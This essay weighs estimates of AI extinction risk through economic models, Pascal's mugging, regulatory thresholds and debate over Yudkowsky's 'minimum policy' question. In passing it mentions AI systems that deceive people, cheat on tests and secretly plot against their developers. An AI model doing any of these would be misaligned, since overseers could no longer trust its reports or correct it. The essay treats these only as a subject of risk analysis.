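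Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who includes them would accept much longer delays, because future people would lose far more from extinction than from a delay. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient decides whether to have an operation, while a few companies and governments could make this choice for everyone.

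### What a planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much more cautious results by counting consumption instead of years of life. They imagine a planner who wants what is best for humanity and must decide whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. Without it, the economy grows 1.75% a year. With it, either everyone dies at once or the economy grows 30% a year forever. The planner values future well-being 3% less for each year of delay.

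Her decision depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called θ (theta), which also measures aversion to risk. The value of consuming an amount C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same value. When θ is above 1, the total value stays below 1/(θ − 1) however rich people become. A planner with a high θ won't risk much for growth, because people already have most of the value that consumption can give them.

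| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner favour a θ above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals treat risk, and use 1.5 for their main results. Whether the risk is 2%, 5% or 20%, a planner with a θ of 1.5 refuses to build the AI and a planner with a θ of 1 builds it, so the decision depends on θ rather than on where p(doom) falls in that range.

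The limits also depend on how far people today live above subsistence, the level at which the model treats life as no better than death. The published limits imply that people in the model now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If they consumed only 100 times subsistence, a planner with a θ of 1.5 would accept a risk of up to about 6%. She would build the AI at a risk of 2% or 5% but not 20%, so under this less extreme assumption the size of the risk would again affect her decision.

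Because it may be impossible to stop the AI from being built, Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk completely. With a θ of 1, she would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The same formula gives 34% for a 2% risk, 65% for 5% and 98% for 20%.

These sacrifices are less severe than they look, because the people who make them live in an economy that grows by 30% a year. That growth would make up for a 34% cut in about 17 months and a 98% cut in about 14 years. Even so, actual spending is far lower. The paper cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and another that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

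Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but this follows only if more investment would reduce the risk. The planner in their model pays for complete safety, which nobody knows how to supply, so the 34% is the value of removing the danger and not a sensible research budget.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes say that people who worry about a small chance of AI catastrophe are ignoring common sense because the stakes are vast. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger sum the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small Pascal thinks the chance is, the mugger can promise a reward so large that, multiplied by that chance, it is still worth more than the wallet. Most people think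 Pascal should keep his wallet, which suggests that something is wrong with simply multiplying the probability by the reward when the probability is tiny and the reward is huge.

Some arguments for reducing extinction risk do multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. By that count, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, so even a very doubtful project could seem more valuable than curing a major disease. The calculations for halving a 2% risk, by contrast, count only the 8 billion people alive now.

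One response to the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested doing this for probabilities below one in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and healthy men of that age didn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton puts his own limit far lower, at about one in 2 quadrillion. A probability of 2% is 200 times Buffon's limit, so it is too high to ignore under either rule.

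As with the lists of scenarios, any such limit has to apply to the total risk. Otherwise someone could divide a 2% risk into 400 routes, each with a one in 20,000 chance, and dismiss them all.

Safety regulators take much smaller risks seriously. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year intolerable when an industry imposes it on the public. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, its limit is one in 5,000 a year. If the risk of extinction were the same every year until 2100, the three estimates would compare as follows.

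| Risk by 2100 | Risk per year | Compared with one in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | one in 3,700 | 2.7 times as high |
| 5% | one in 1,400 | 7 times as high |
| 20% | one in 330 | 30 times as high |

Risks of 2%, 5% and 20% are all above both limits. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% would be about one in 20,000 a year, which is below both limits but still far above one in a million, the level at which the regulator usually stops asking for further precautions.

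European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they must prepare for losses with a yearly probability of 0.5%. A 2% risk of AI catastrophe over the next four years would also be about 0.5% per year.

A regulator might reject a 2% estimate of AI catastrophe because, unlike most insurers' figures, it isn't based on past records. But someone who believes the estimate can't dismiss the danger by saying that 2% is tiny.

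### What can one person change?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) sets a lower threshold, arguing that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. The chance of extinction would be lower than 1%, because humanity might survive the technology. If the technology had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1% over the decade, or one in 10,000 a year, which is exactly the British limit for the public.

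A commenter called fergusq replied that a risk also has to be neglected and tractable before people should work on it. He argued that companies, universities and governments already take AI risk seriously, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The second objection is weaker now that AI systems have begun to deceive people and cheat on tests, because researchers can study that behaviour directly. But fergusq is right that a large risk isn't enough to make a particular project worthwhile.

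Someone may put the risk of AI catastrophe at 90% because she thinks alignment is impossible. She has no reason to fund alignment research, although she may have a strong reason to campaign for a ban. A second person may put the risk at 2% but think a missing safety test accounts for half of it. This second person has a better reason to work on safety, because introducing the test would lower the risk by one percentage point.

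An individual's share of any reduction is usually small. If 1,000 mathematicians together lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each would lower it by one in a million on average, saving 8,000 expected lives. One in a million is far below Buffon's limit, but if all 1,000 declined to do the work for that reason, none of the 8 million expected lives would be saved. Voters in a large election face a similar problem. The comparison with voters holds only if there is good reason to think the group can succeed, and nobody has shown that yet for mathematicians. According to Gowers, even Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term.

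Gowers also describes how the estimate can affect a person's sense of duty. He had avoided thinking about AI risk partly because he was afraid of what he might conclude. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. A 2% estimate might trouble him less, but how much good his effort would do depends on what he can change.

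### Which policy would be enough?

Yudkowsky thinks people should stop exchanging p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full the X thread where he explains why. He had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and just as they seemed to listen, they began trading p(doom)s instead.

His first complaint is that a useful estimate has to specify what people will do about the danger. He adds that two people can give the same number for completely different reasons, and that most people lack the training in calibration to give a meaningful one. Forcing vague intuitions into a number may also distort them. In practice, he thinks, people have come to use the figure to signal their identity, like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary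 and sufficient to prevent extinction.

His question can reveal differences between people who give the same number. Two people may both say 20%, one because she fears that companies will rush to build superintelligence, and the other because she expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus. The first might ask for an international halt and the second for strict controls on laboratories that make DNA. The question can also reveal agreement. One commenter describes an argument about free speech that made no progress until he suggested specific rules for social media, which the other man quickly accepted.

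Several readers found the question hard to answer. One asked whose policy Yudkowsky had in mind, since a United Nations treaty, American regulations and decisions by the heads of AI companies differ greatly. The same reader thought asking for a single policy draws attention to dramatic measures, when several smaller ones together might be enough. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some risk, so "prevent" could mean reducing the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero.

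A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, where someone can suggest replacing the hinge without stating the probability that this will work. Another commenter replied that doors are much easier to predict than the future. He imagined asking people in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. He would instead ask which policies best support peace, and how. A similar question about AI would let people compare policies without claiming that any of them guarantees safety.

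Other readers defended the numbers. One, who thinks a lot about how to prevent an AI takeover, said he constantly estimates its probability under different assumptions, such as that AI systems are secretly plotting against their developers or that a responsible company has a three-year lead. Such conditional estimates address Yudkowsky's first complaint.

One reader answered Yudkowsky's question with a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce through a military treaty. Almost everyone, however dangerous they think superintelligence is, would agree that this would prevent a catastrophe from it if the halt held. But the halt would be extremely expensive. Two people could agree that it would work and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%.
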